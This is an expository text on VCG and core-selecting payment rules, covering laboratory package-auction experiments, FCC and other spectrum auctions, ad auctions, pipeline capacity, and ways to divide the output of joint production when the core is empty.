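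The price of each item rose in steps while participants competed for it. In each round, they could bid for any number of packages at the current prices. The auctioneer kept all the bids and chose the combination with the highest total, and winners paid what they bid. The outcome was therefore always in the reported core, but it could be far from the true core.

The auctioneer treats a package as worth nothing to a bidder who never bids for it. Kagel and colleagues prove that the outcome is efficient if each bidder bids aggressively enough for the package it would get in the efficient allocation. The gap between its value and its highest bid must be no larger for that package than for the package it wins. Bidders can ignore every other package without harming efficiency, so the question is whether they find the package they would get in the efficient allocation.

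Participants skipped many packages. Over a whole auction, global bidders bid on an average of 6.0 of the 15 packages when there were four items and 17.6 of the 63 when there were six. In four-item auctions, local bidders bid on an average of 2.1 of the 3 packages made up only of items they wanted; in six-item auctions, they bid on 5.1 of 7. Participants mostly bid on whichever package was most profitable at current prices.

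Kagel and colleagues also simulated bidders who bid only for their most profitable package. They called a set of values easy if these simulated bidders always reached an efficient allocation, and hard otherwise. With easy values, the students reached full efficiency in 89 per cent of four-item auctions and 82 per cent of six-item auctions, compared with 35 and 40 per cent respectively with hard values.

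The benefit of package bidding also depended on bidders' values. Kagel and colleagues ran the same cases as a simultaneous ascending auction, in which people bid for items separately and may win only part of the package they need. On a scale where a random allocation scores zero, package bidding was 11 to 14 percentage points more efficient in the easy cases and about 3 points less efficient in the hardest cases.

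Few outcomes were in the true core. Kagel and colleagues regrouped the cases by how close the simulations came to the core, and even in the group with the best results only 19 per cent of auctions reached it. Average revenue was 90 to 93 per cent of the minimum revenue in the true core. Free-riding by the local bidders seems to be one cause. Losing local bidders could still have profited by bidding more in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for losing global bidders. Another cause was that provisional winners usually stopped bidding, and by the time someone outbid them, prices might have risen too far for them to return.

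The follow-up experiment in *Ascending prices and package bidding* (Kagel, Lien and Milgrom, 2014) shows that people do not choose packages by price alone. Bidders now paid a fixed shipping cost, which made the items worth more together. They tended to bid for the package that matched their role, such as all six items for someone labelled the global bidder. This helped when the efficient allocation gave everything to the global bidder or divided the items between the local bidders. When the efficient allocation split the items between the global bidder and a local bidder, the label was misleading and outcomes were usually inefficient.

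Local bidders in this experiment often bid for items that were worthless to them, as L2 did with its bid for the pair, and then stopped before those bids could win. These bids pushed up the price for the other local bidder, which made it easier for the two of them to beat the global bidder and improved efficiency. Computed equilibria that rule out such bids therefore omit a strategy that students found on their own.

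### The combinatorial clock auction

Governments have used a different format, also called the combinatorial clock auction. Prices rise first, then bidders submit sealed package bids, and a core-selecting rule sets the payments. Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf (2013) tested this format against the simultaneous ascending auction in *Do core-selecting Combinatorial Clock Auctions always lead to high efficiency?* One set of values resembled a single-band spectrum sale, and the other a sale across several bands. Sales like these can have thousands of possible packages.

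Participants bid for only a fraction of the packages they valued. They chose packages based on synergies and on how profitable the packages looked after the clock rounds. The combinatorial clock auction raised less revenue than the simultaneous ascending auction under both sets of values, and it was significantly less efficient in the multi-band sale.

Missing bids can cause both problems. If nobody bids for the packages in the efficient allocation, the auctioneer cannot choose that allocation. Winners also pay less when losing bids are missing, as when G bids nothing in the running example.

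These results are a reason for caution about auctions with many packages, but not a reason to prefer VCG to core-selecting payments. VCG would use the same incomplete bids, and on any given set of bids it never raises more revenue than a core-selecting rule.

### First-price bids for five items

First-price package auctions have also done well in a more recent experiment with more than two items. Bedard, Goeree and colleagues (2023), in *Sealed-bid versus ascending spectrum auctions*, based their design on an Australian mobile spectrum sale. Three bidders competed for five items, and each could win at most three. Some needed two adjacent items to make a good profit and others needed three. One item was worth less than the rest. The participants, 144 students in Sydney, stayed in the same groups of three for 15 auctions.

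In the first-price auction, each person made six bids, one for each package size of one, two or three items, both with and without the less valuable item. Average efficiency in this auction, on a scale where a random allocation scores zero, was above 90 per cent for every mix of bidders. The simultaneous ascending auction had an average efficiency of less than two thirds, and its bidders often lost money because they won only part of the package they needed. Payoffs in the first-price auction were also closer to the true core.

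Bedard and colleagues also tested a simpler first-price auction, in which people first bid for a number of items and then bid to avoid the less valuable one. It was less efficient than the auction that asked for all six bids at once. Six bids are manageable, but the number of packages grows exponentially with the number of items, so larger auctions could have the same problem of missing bids.

Bedard and colleagues found that first-price raised more on average than VCG would have raised from honest bidders. They calculated the VCG revenue and did not have participants play VCG. VCG payments would always have been in the core with these values, so the experiment does not show how first-price compares when VCG payments fall outside it.

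The participants may also have found it unusually easy to judge how much to bid. Those who needed two items valued a good pair at 85 to 115, and those who needed three valued a good set at 135 to 185. These ranges are narrow compared with Marszalec's, where a local bidder's value ranged from 0 to 100. The first-price auction did about as well when participants did not know how the experimenters had set their rivals' values, but these participants could still learn from facing the same two rivals 15 times. Each version of the auction had only eight groups, and Bedard and colleagues call for more replications.

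### Students and small stakes

Marszalec's participants earned about £35 each for a session of up to two and a half hours, so a mistake in any one round cost them little. A telecoms company can spend months preparing for a spectrum auction and hire specialist advisers, so it is unlikely to misunderstand the rules and bid far above its value. The low efficiency of VCG among students is therefore weak evidence about professional bidders. The high revenue from first-price auctions is also weak evidence, since advisers would probably notice that their client could earn more by bidding less.

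Collusion could be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. Marszalec's participants could not talk to each other and met new rivals every round. Earlier experiments had found that communication and repeated play with the same opponents make collusion easier, and firms in the same industry may meet in one auction after another.

Free-riding could also be worse when many local bidders have to outbid a global bidder together, and a two-item experiment cannot show how much they would shade their bids.

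Companies may also care about what their rivals win. Bedard and colleagues suspect that established telecoms companies prefer ascending auctions because they can react if a new competitor is about to win a lot of spectrum. The students earned money only from their own items, so they had no such reason to keep a rival out.

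## Evidence from real auctions

The problems that theory predicts for VCG occur even in auctions among telecoms companies, which have far more at stake than students in a laboratory and can pay advisers to work out what to bid. In its 2016–17 incentive auction, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US spectrum regulator, bought frequencies from television stations and sold them to mobile carriers. Some carriers outbid a rival for particular frequencies and paid nothing for them.

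### Free blocks in DeKalb and Kenosha

The carriers first bid for a number of blocks in each of 416 areas, without knowing which frequencies they would get. According to the FCC, treating the blocks as interchangeable saves time. If buyers want five licences and only four similar ones are for sale, raising all four prices by one step may take four rounds when the licences are auctioned separately, but takes only one when they share a single price. The winners then made sealed bids for particular blocks in an assignment stage, where the VCG formula determined any extra payment.

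Maniyar reproduces Ausubel and Baranov's figures for the area covering DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin:

| Blocks | Winner | Winner's bid for them | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dish | Nothing | Nothing |
| B to D | T-Mobile | $3.5 million | Nothing |
| E to G | U.S. Cellular | $8.7 million | Nothing |

U.S. Cellular's payment for block G was zero, although Dish had bid about $237,000 for it. This implies that Dish would not have won G even without U.S. Cellular's bid, probably because each carrier's blocks had to be next to each other. If Dish had taken G, the other two carriers would have had to take A to C and D to F, which would have moved T-Mobile off its blocks too. T-Mobile's bid and U.S. Cellular's bid were each enough to prevent this. Neither carrier alone therefore reduced the value of what the other bidders won, as with the two winners in the $2 billion example.

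Together, though, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular did keep Dish from winning block G. In any core outcome they would have paid at least $237,000 between them, which VCG-nearest would have split into about $118,500 each. That total is only 2 per cent of the $12.2 million they bid, so a core-selecting rule would have resolved Dish's objection and still left the government with very little. Maniyar's most equal core division would have given the government much more. T-Mobile would have kept its full marginal contribution of $3.5 million, and U.S. Cellular and the government would have had $4.35 million each. But these calculations assume the same bids, and carriers who expected to pay millions for a position would have had good reason to bid less.

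DeKalb and Kenosha was one of three areas where the assignment stage raised nothing. According to Bünz and colleagues, revenue was often low at this stage.

The designers chose VCG for the assignment stage because it would collect less there than a core-selecting rule, leaving carriers more to spend in the first stage. By law, the carriers' payments had to cover the cost of clearing the television stations. The FCC tested whether they did during the first stage, without counting anything carriers might pay later for particular frequencies. If carriers had held money back for the assignment stage, the auction might have had to clear fewer stations and sell less spectrum. The auction as a whole raised $19.3 billion net. Prasad and colleagues cite a review of the auction's design which suggests that a core-selecting rule could have avoided some of the zero payments but would have caused practical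 difficulties in other stages.

The FCC kept package bids out of the first stage because of the same cost test. It checked after every round whether revenue covered the cost, and it could not risk the auction passing in one round and failing in the next. Package auctions carry that risk because revenue can fall as bidding continues.

Assignment stages can involve much larger sums. The FCC's *Auction 110 Assignment Phase Technical Guide* (2021) describes a later auction, of frequencies around 3.45 GHz, in which carriers again paid for particular frequencies on top of the price of their blocks. Next TV's *FCC’s Latest 5G Spectrum Auction Adds $600 Million-Plus in Assignment Phase* reports that the first stage raised $21.89 billion and the assignment stage another $626 million.

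### The combinatorial clock auction

Outside the United States, core-selecting rules have mostly come into use through the combinatorial clock auction. It usually runs as follows:

1. The auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence. Each bidder names the one package it would buy at those prices. Prices rise wherever bidders want more than is for sale, until demand no longer exceeds supply.
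2. In a supplementary round, bidders make sealed bids for as many packages as the rules allow. Activity rules tie these bids to earlier choices, so that a bidder cannot stay quiet while prices rise and then bid high at the end.
3. The auctioneer takes the bids from both phases, accepts at most one from each bidder and chooses the combination with the highest total. A core-selecting rule then sets the payments.
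4. If the licences were interchangeable, an assignment stage decides who gets which frequencies. Before the incentive auction, most regulators used a core-selecting rule here too.

The early rounds help bidders find out which packages they might win, so that they can concentrate on those in the supplementary round. (In the laboratory, participants still left out many packages they valued.)

Prasad and colleagues list Australia, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have sold spectrum with core-selecting auctions. Bünz and colleagues cite a 2017 count of more than 15 spectrum sales by combinatorial clock auction, which together raised over $20 billion. They add that governments have also used the format to sell offshore wind rights. VCG-nearest is the most common payment rule.

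This record shows that regulators can run these auctions at scale and that governments are willing to defend the results. It does not show that core payments raised more money than VCG would have. Revenue depends heavily on who bids. The FCC's first auction of AWS-3 licences raised $41.3 billion net, more than twice as much as the incentive auction. Verizon and AT&T were the biggest winners in the AWS-3 auction, but in the incentive auction Verizon made no bids and AT&T's final commitments were only about $0.9 billion. Comparing the two totals would mostly measure the change in these companies' bidding.

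### What published bids can reveal

Regulators seldom publish all the bids, but Canada did so for two combinatorial clock auctions. Its 2014 sale of 700 MHz spectrum raised C$5.27 billion, and its 2015 sale of 2500 MHz spectrum raised C$755 million. Both used a core-selecting rule, so the payments were in the reported core. Anyone can use the published bids to calculate the VCG payments for those same bids and see how much the core bounds added.

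That gap is easy to misread, because companies chose their bids knowing that a core-selecting rule would set the payments. Suppose L1 and L2 had shaded their bids to 34 and 26 against G's 60, as in one of the equilibria described earlier. VCG payments calculated from these bids would also be 34 and 26, so the core bounds would appear to add nothing. With honest bids of 48 and 40, the core bounds add 28 to the total VCG payment. A small gap calculated from published bids could therefore mean that VCG would have worked well, or that bidders had already shaded their bids until both rules gave nearly the same payments.

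Companies keep their true values for the licences secret, and a regulator cannot sell the same licences again to the same companies under the other payment rule. Field data can therefore show whether a payment was in the reported core, but not whether it was in the true core or whether the licences went to the companies that valued them most.

The same problem makes it hard to catch bidders who try to raise their rivals' payments. L2's bid of 70 for the pair, when it wanted only item B, shifted part of its bill to L1. A regulator could not easily tell such a bid by a telecoms company from an honest offer for a larger package that the company narrowly failed to win. Large losing bids show that a bidder had an opportunity to raise its rivals' payments, but are weak evidence that it meant to.

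### Weighting by reserve prices

Prices are easier to observe than values, and a government may have to explain why two companies paid different amounts for similar spectrum. VCG-nearest can make the difference harder to explain because it does not account for how much each winner buys. Suppose a national carrier wins licences with reserve prices totalling 300 million, a regional carrier wins licences with reserve prices totalling 20 million, and the two must together pay 32 million more than their VCG payments. An equal split adds 16 million to each bill, which is about 5 per cent of the national carrier's reserve total and 80 per cent of the regional carrier's.

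Australia has instead weighted the winners by reserve price, as did Canada in its 2019 auction. In this example, the national carrier would pay 30 million of the extra amount and the regional carrier 2 million, which is 10 per cent of each carrier's reserve price. Bünz and colleagues point out that reserve prices do not depend on the bids, unlike VCG payoffs, which could also be used as weights.

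The weights make the extra charge proportionate but do not make prices equal. If items A and B had the same reserve price in the running example, L1 would still pay 34 and L2 26, because their VCG payments differ by 8. A government that cared more about equal prices could set Erdil and Klemperer's reference payments in proportion to the spectrum each company wins. There is little theory on how reserve-price weights affect bidding. The computed equilibrium described earlier used equal reserve prices, so it was a poor test of weights meant for licences of very different sizes.

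### The 2026 US auction

The FCC used a much simpler payment rule for its 2026 spectrum auction. The auction, its first in four years, offered 200 AWS-3 licences and closed in June, according to *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* (Neenan, 2026). The FCC states that each winner paid the sum of its winning bids, minus any discount for small businesses or rural providers. Unlike VCG and minimum-revenue core rules, this rule does not require calculating what would have happened without a particular bidder.

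Cellco Partnership, part of Verizon, won 82 licences for $3.16 billion, close to nine tenths of the total, according to the FCC's *Bidder Summary* (2026). AT&T bought ten for $121 million. These results cannot show whether package bids would have changed the allocation, because the payments do not show how much the losing bidders valued combinations of licences. Broadband Communities' *First FCC Spectrum Auction in 4 Years Yields $3.5 Billion* reports that the FCC must hold its next auction by July 2027, for at least 100 megahertz in the upper C-band.

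### VCG in online advertising

VCG has been used more regularly in advertising than in spectrum auctions. In 2014, Facebook used it to sell ads, while Google and Microsoft sold search ads through the generalised second-price auction. In that auction, the highest bidder gets the most prominent position, the second-highest gets the next, and each pays per click the bid of the advertiser just below.

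Suppose two positions attract 100 and 60 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 5, 4 and 3. If the first advertiser left, the second would gain 40 clicks worth 4 each, and the third would gain 60 worth 3 each. The first advertiser's VCG payment is therefore 160 + 180 = 340, or 3.40 per click. The second pays 180, or 3 per click. The first advertiser would pay 4 per click in the generalised second-price auction if everyone bid honestly.

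But honest bidding is not generally an equilibrium in that auction. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) shows that the auction's lowest-revenue equilibrium gives the same payments as VCG. In this equilibrium, the second advertiser in the example bids 3.40, so the first pays 3.40 per click under either rule.

This example also shows why Google hesitated to switch. It had introduced the generalised second-price auction in February 2002. Within months its engineer Eric Veach devised a truthful alternative, which the economist Hal Varian recognised as VCG. Advertisers used to bidding below their true values would have had to raise their bids under VCG. VCG was also harder to explain, and the existing auction was growing so fast that it took up much of the engineers' time. Google shelved the idea that summer.

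Google reconsidered VCG for ads that it places on other websites to match the text of the page, and introduced a version close to VCG in late 2012. These ads also competed in exchanges that used second-price auctions. Bidding truthfully is best under both VCG and second-price rules, so an advertiser could use the same bid in both. VCG could also price new layouts, such as a single enlarged ad, which can sometimes get more clicks when that ad is much more relevant than the rest.

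Varian and Harris think that most of the known problems with VCG do not matter for these ads. Theory supports them when the ads appear in a plain list, because each advertiser wants only one position. The positions are then substitutes, and VCG payments are in the core. Enlarged ads can change this, because several small ads may have to outbid one large one. Suppose an enlarged ad is worth 10 to an advertiser who wants nothing smaller, and two small ads that fit in the same space are worth 8 and 7 to their advertisers. VCG shows the small ads and charges 3 and 2 for them, a total of 5, although the first advertiser would have paid 10.

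A core-selecting rule would collect 10 here, but a website has only a moment to choose its ads and set prices, and the constraint generation described earlier can take seconds or even hours in large auctions. Prasad and colleagues describe faster algorithms by Niazadeh and colleagues, which move towards core prices without computing them exactly. Niazadeh and colleagues tested these on a type of advertising auction where the best allocation is easy to find. The results are promising for ads but may not carry over to spectrum auctions, where the best allocation is hard to find.

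### Advice to video advertisers

Many display-ad exchanges began replacing second-price auctions with first-price auctions in 2017, partly because of calls for more transparency, and the industry had completed the change by 2019. Winners now pay what they bid, so payments are always in the reported core, and advertisers use software to decide how far below their values to bid. Unlike spectrum sales, these auctions run constantly, so advertisers can adjust their bids after each one. To help them, exchanges report the lowest bid that would have won.

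With a single ad slot, that figure is the second-highest bid. It is harder to define for a commercial break in an online video, where several ads win together. In the earlier example from *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising*, two 15-second ads that each bid 10 together win a 30-second break against a longer ad that also bid 10. Calculated naively, the figure is zero for each winner, which is also its VCG payment.

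Advice based on a core calculation is safer because it limits the two short ads' combined discount to 10, so both could cut their bids to 5 without letting the long ad win. VCG payments give the losing ad no useful information, since a loser's payment is zero. The proposed solution is to tell a loser how far it could raise its bid and still lose, which for the long ad is up to 20.

The two kinds of advice conflict if winners and losers both follow them. If the short ads each cut their bids to 7, for a total of 14, the long ad would win with any bid above 14. The paper therefore defines a "bicore", the set of discounts for winners and raises for losers that leave the current allocation optimal even if everyone adopts them. In this example, the winners' discounts and the loser's raise can add up to at most 10.

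The paper uses records from a real ad exchange to simulate how bids would change under advice based on VCG, the core and the bicore, and compares the results. The simulated advertisers follow the advice mechanically, so the simulations can test whether a type of advice leads to stable bids, but not how advertisers would behave if they tried to exploit it.

### A proposal for gas pipelines

VCG and core payments may also be useful for sharing capacity in networks. European pipeline operators now sell gas capacity in simultaneous ascending auctions, although a buyer needs a complete route from a gas source to its customers. Csáji and Csercsik propose an auction in which each buyer states where gas may enter the network, where the gas should leave, how much the buyer wants and what it would pay. The auctioneer then finds the routes. Their paper presents a mathematical proposal with worked examples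 and does not report on an auction in use.

VCG payments are provably in the core if every buyer can use every source at the same price and does not care which one supplies its gas. The best plan then never needs to send gas in both directions through the same pipe, and buyers compete for capacity without depending on each other.

VCG payments can fall outside the core when long-term contracts or political agreements tie a buyer to a particular source. Suppose a pipe between East and West can carry a net flow of one unit in either direction. There is one buyer in each region, who may use only gas from the other region. Each buyer wants two units, worth 10 per unit, and there are no other costs. Either buyer alone could get one unit, worth 10. Together they can get two units each, worth 40 in total, because their orders cancel out in the pipe.

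Each buyer's marginal contribution is 30, so VCG would give them a total of 60 and leave the auctioneer with a loss of 20, which is worse than canceling the auction. If each buyer could use its nearest source, neither would need the pipe. Each would then contribute 20, and the VCG payments of zero would be in the core.

For networks with restricted sources, Csáji and Csercsik propose a price at each location that reflects how much one more unit of capacity would add to total value. They prove that these payments are always in the core. In the example, the pipe has spare capacity after the two orders cancel out, so its price is zero and each buyer keeps 20. The auctioneer earns money only from pipes that are full. These prices do not guarantee honest bids, because a large buyer could ask for less gas to free up space in a full pipe and lower the price of the capacity it still uses.

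## Sharing joint production when there may be no seller

The pipeline auctioneer who would lose money under VCG could cancel the sale. When people produce something together, there may be no auctioneer or seller. Their marginal contributions rarely add up to exactly the output, and nobody is there to keep the money left over if the total is less, or to cover the difference if it is more.

### Three small teams

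Two workers make 100 together and nothing apart. If either leaves, output falls by 100, so each has a marginal contribution of 100. Paying each worker that amount would take 200, twice what they make. Core payments are feasible because the core contains every split of the 100 that gives neither worker less than zero.

In another case, any two of three people can make the full 100. One person alone makes nothing, and a third adds nothing to a pair. Everyone's marginal contribution is zero, so VCG would pay nobody and leave the whole 100 unclaimed. The core is empty because each of the three pairs would need at least 100, and each person belongs to two pairs, so the shares would have to total at least 150, more than the 100 available. Bargaining could continue indefinitely. If A and B agree to split the 100 equally, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A, who now has nothing, can then offer C 50 and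 keep 50.

An owner with two workers is closer to an auction, because the owner can take whatever is left after paying the workers. Suppose all three make 100 together, and neither the owner alone nor the workers alone can make anything. If the owner and one worker can make 60, each worker adds 40, so VCG pays the workers 80 in total and the owner keeps 20. If the owner and one worker can make only 20, each worker adds 80, so VCG pays the workers 160 and the owner must find 60 from outside. If the owner and one worker can make y, the owner keeps 2y − 100, which is a loss when y is less than 50, half the full output.

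A seller in an ordinary auction never faces this loss, because no bidder's VCG payment is negative. But here each worker's participation lets the other two make more, so VCG pays each worker.

The earlier proof that nobody can get more than their marginal contribution in the core did not depend on having a seller, so the same limit applies here. Adding it up over all participants gives

W(N) = sum of the core payoffs ≤ m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

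In the core, the whole output is divided and no participant receives more than their marginal contribution. If the marginal contributions add up to less than the output, no division can meet both conditions, so the core is empty. If they add up to more, VCG needs outside money because it pays each participant their full marginal contribution.

The core can be empty even when the individual contributions sum to more than the output. Suppose a fourth person joins the three people above and adds 40, but only when all three are present. The four make 140 together. If any one of them left, the rest would make 100, so each contributes 40. These contributions total 160, so VCG would need 20 from outside. The core is empty because the original three would have to receive at least 150 in total to keep every pair from leaving, and there is only 140 to share.

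### When contributions add up exactly

Competition can remove the imbalance. Suppose two workers and two workshops can form pairs that each make 50. Total output is 100, but each worker and workshop contributes 50, for a sum of 200. If a third, identical workshop is added, output stays at 100 because there are only two workers. Each worker still contributes 50, but no workshop contributes anything, since a spare one can replace it. The contributions then sum to 100, and the only core division gives each worker 50.

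Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, use the term full appropriation for this outcome, in which everyone receives exactly what they add to society, and argue that it is what perfect competition means. A participant has no bargaining power left only if their trading partners can do just as well with someone else, which requires that the participant already receives everything they add. In the example, a workshop earns nothing with or without its worker, so it loses nothing if the worker leaves.

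Full appropriation requires more than efficient prices. Suppose a firm's only worker supplies ten hours, of which the first adds 10 to output, the second 9, and so on down to 1. The efficient hourly wage is 1, the amount the last hour adds, so the worker earns 10 for work that adds 55. The worker has market power, because offering only five hours would raise the wage to 6 and their earnings to 30. If ten workers each supplied one hour instead, each would earn 1, which is also how much output would fall if one of them left.

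Makowski and Ostroy make the same point about firms. A sole producer with constant returns to scale earns no profit at efficient prices, even if society would lose a great deal without its product. They mention Edwin Land, who invented the Polaroid camera, as an example. Full appropriation typically holds when there is a continuum of participants, each too small to affect prices, and not too many kinds of goods, though they have found examples with finitely many traders. *Appropriation and Efficiency* (1995) adds that markets also need protection against coordination failures over which goods to produce.

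When the budget balances exactly, VCG also agrees with market prices, because both pay people their marginal contributions without outside money. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2025) prove that VCG runs a deficit exactly when more than one set of Lindahl prices supports the efficient choice. Lindahl prices are personal prices that lead every user of a shared project to want the efficient choice and the supplier to provide it. Suppose a bridge would cost a company 60 to build, and two villages value it at 50 each. Any prices are Lindahl prices if neither village pays more than 50 and together they pay at least 60, so a village's price can be as low as 10. VCG charges each village that lowest price, 10, and pays the company the highest possible total, 100, which leaves a deficit of 80. If the bridge cost 100, the only Lindahl prices would be 50 and 50, and the budget would balance, but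 the bridge would create no surplus to share.

### Choosing a division when output is known

If everyone knows what each group can make, nobody can gain by misreporting it, so the main reason for using VCG disappears. The participants can look for a core division directly, and in two large classes of production problems they are sure to find one.

Guillermo Owen identified the first class in 1975. In a linear production game, participants own resources, and each product uses resources in fixed proportions. A coalition pools what its members own and makes the most valuable mix of products. Suppose a chair takes one plank and one day of work and sells for 30, while a table takes three planks and one day and sells for 50. Ann has 12 planks, Ben has four days and Cal has two. Together they can earn at most 240, by making three chairs and three tables.

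One more plank would raise this total by 10, and one more day would raise it by 20. Paying people for their resources at these shadow prices gives Ann 120, Ben 80 and Cal 40, which uses up the 240 exactly. The division is in the core. At these prices, the resources in a chair cost 30 and those in a table cost 50, so no group can make products worth more than its members already receive for their resources. Ann and Ben, for instance, could make four tables worth 200, which is what they have. VCG would pay 240, 140 and 40, or 180 more than the output. (The location prices that Csáji and Csercsik propose for pipelines work in a similar way.)

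Shadow prices give people a reason to hold back resources. If Ben offers only 1.9 of his four days, planks are no longer scarce, the price of a day rises to 50 and he earns 95 instead of 80. Output falls to 195. The division is therefore safe from this kind of withholding only if the others can see how many days Ben has.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971 that the core is also non-empty in convex games, where a participant adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group inside it. This is the reverse of bidder-submodularity, the condition that keeps VCG payments in the core of an auction. If the participants in a convex game join one at a time, in any order, and each receives what they add on joining, the resulting division is in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over every order, so it is in the core too.

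Suppose the owner and one worker make 20, and the owner and both workers make 100. This game is convex because the first worker to join the owner adds 20 and the second adds 80. If each person gets what they add when joining in that order, the owner gets 0 and the workers get 20 and 80. The Shapley value gives 40 to the owner and 30 to each worker. If the owner and one worker make 60 instead, the second worker adds only 40, so the game is not convex, although its core is not empty.

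In a convex game, each player adds the most value by joining last, and VCG pays every player as if they had joined last. The gains from teamwork that make the core easy to reach therefore also put VCG into deficit.

### The least core

When the core is empty, some group will fall short of what it could make alone, and the participants can only limit the damage. The least core does this by making the largest shortfall as small as possible. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, who want to divide payments among creators whose work an AI model draws on, write it as a linear programme:

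minimise ε ≥ 0, subject to the shares adding up to W(N) and every coalition S receiving at least W(S) − ε.

Any two of the three people can make 100, so the three pairs' demands total 300. The shares sum to 100 and each counts in two pairs, so the pairs receive 200 in total. They are 100 short between them, so at least one pair must be short by 33.33 or more. Equal shares of 33.33 achieve this minimum, since every pair then receives 66.67. No other division does, because all three pairs would have to be short by the same amount, which requires equal shares.

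This shortfall also measures how fragile the team is. If leaving cost a pair 33.33 in legal fees or lost time, no pair would gain from it. Mary's partnership was much closer to stability when it earned 101. Its least core then gave Mary 77 and each junior 12, which left every pair short by only 1.

Harris and colleagues note that when every group makes either the full amount or nothing, the core is non-empty exactly when somebody has a veto, meaning that no group can succeed without that person. The core is therefore non-empty for the two workers who make nothing apart, since both have a veto, but empty for the three people, since none of them does.

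The least core can contain many divisions. Harris and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of squared shares, which favours equality. Game theorists often instead use the nucleolus, which also reduces the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on.

### Private costs

The argument for paying people their marginal contributions applies again when they know things about their own work that others don't. Groves studied a conglomerate in which a head office allocates resources to divisions. Each manager observes local conditions, sends the head office a message and then makes decisions for the division. A manager who keeps only the division's own profit may lie to get more resources.

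One remedy is to pay a wage for making the right decision and nothing otherwise, but the head has to know what the right decision was. Profit sharing requires much less information, but a mistake by one manager cuts everybody's pay. Groves's scheme gives each manager the division's actual profit, plus the profit the head expects from the other divisions given the messages, minus a fixed charge. The manager's expected pay then rises and falls one for one with the expected profit of the whole organisation, so the manager earns most by sending honest messages and making good decisions. A poor decision in another division doesn't affect the manager's pay, though a false message from that division can. Groves assumes that conditions in each division are independent of conditions in the others.

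With ten managers, an extra unit of expected profit raises total expected pay by ten units, so fixed charges can balance the budget at only one level of profit. Groves set this problem aside by treating pay as a "success indicator" that need not match any fraction of the organisation's profit, but a partnership that has to pay its members from what it earns cannot treat pay this way.

Suppose two workers can complete a job that earns 100, at private costs of 20 and 30. The surplus is 50, and each worker's marginal contribution is all of it. VCG therefore pays the first worker 70 and the second 80, for a total of 150. The simplest way to balance the budget is to subtract the same amount from each, here 25, which leaves payments of 45 and 55.

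### Balanced VCG payments

Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, show what this adjustment does to the division. After VCG payments are shifted by a common amount so that they add up to zero, participant i ends up with

mᵢ + [W(N) − (m₁ + … + mₙ)] / n.

Each participant gets their separable contribution, another name for the marginal contribution, plus an equal share of the remainder. Cooperative game theorists already knew this division as the egalitarian non-separable contribution value. Funaki and colleagues derive it for groups that choose among several options, but the formula can divide any output. The remainder is often negative in production, in which case everyone bears an equal share of the deficit:

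| Team | Marginal contributions | Adjustment for each | Final shares | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two workers | 100, 100 | −50 | 50, 50 | Yes |
| Three people, any two suffice | 0, 0, 0 | +33.33 | 33.33 each | Core is empty |
| Owner and two workers, one worker makes 60 | 100, 40, 40 | −26.67 | 73.33, 13.33, 13.33 | Yes |
| Owner and two workers, one worker makes 20 | 100, 80, 80 | −53.33 | 46.67, 26.67, 26.67 | Yes |
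| Two workers and a bystander | 100, 100, 0 | −33.33 | 66.67, 66.67, −33.33 | No |

The owner does well here because the formula now treats the owner as a participant who contributes 100, rather than as someone who takes what is left.

The division treats all groups that lack just one member alike. If r is the adjustment, the group without i receives W(N without i) − r. When the contributions add up to more than the output, r is negative and every such group receives more than it could make alone. When they add up to less, each of these groups receives r less than it could make alone. This is why the formula gives a division in the least core for the three people and for Mary's partnership at 101.

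Smaller groups have no such protection. The bystander in the table adds nothing but would have to pay 33.33 towards a deficit that the two workers created, and so would leave. The same happens in the running auction example if the seller counts as a participant. The contributions are 88 for the seller, 28 for each local bidder and zero for G. Each participant gives up 14, so G would have to pay 14 despite losing the auction.

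Balancing also gives up the guarantee of honest reporting. The common adjustment depends on everyone's VCG payment, and each person's report affects the payments of the others. In the job that earns 100, the first worker's balanced pay is

50 + ½(first worker's reported cost − second worker's reported cost),

so exaggerating by one unit brings in an extra half unit. If the first worker reports a cost of 60 instead of 20, the job still goes ahead and their pay rises from 45 to 65. But if the second worker also reports 60, the reported costs exceed 100 and the pair turn down a job that would have earned them a surplus of 50.

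Funaki and colleagues also design procedures for people who know one another's preferences, even if an arbitrator does not. In their example, two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, must decide whether to sell or keep an inherited firm. Suppose selling is worth 80 to Sophia and 20 to Victoria, and keeping it is worth 10 to Sophia and 60 to Victoria. Sophia names a price for each option, and the two prices must add up to zero. If Victoria accepts the prices, she chooses an option and pays Sophia its price. If she rejects them, she chooses an option without paying. Victoria can get 60 by rejecting the prices and keeping the firm, so Sophia sets a price of −40 for selling and 40 for keeping. Victoria accepts and chooses to sell. She receives 40 from Sophia and ends up with 60, while Sophia ends up with 40.

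With more players, each player proposes prices to the next, and anyone who rejects cancels all earlier prices. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the group makes the efficient choice, and each player gets what they add to the group of players who come after them. These additions sum to W(N), so the procedure never needs outside money. Moving later is an advantage, but if the order is random, the players' average payoffs equal the Shapley value. Without the right to reject, Victoria would get only 40, the average of what the two options are worth to her. Funaki and colleagues report high efficiency with and without this right in an experiment with two players and two options.

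### Hidden effort

Reports don't help when the problem is how hard people work. In Groves's model, profit sharing leads to the right decisions however small a manager's share is, because a good decision takes the manager no more effort than a bad one. But sharing output can reduce effort. Suppose two partners each add 10 to output with every hour they work, and working a hours gives a partner a disutility of a²/2. Surplus, which is output minus total disutility, is highest when each works ten hours. Output is then 200 and surplus is 100. If they split the output equally, each partner gets only 5 of the 10 that an hour produces, so each stops after five hours. Output falls to 100 and surplus to 75.

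Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argues that free-riding of this kind gives a firm's principal the new role of running pay schemes that do not balance the budget. The argument rests on a theorem that no sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium if pay can depend only on total output and the members always share out exactly what they produce.

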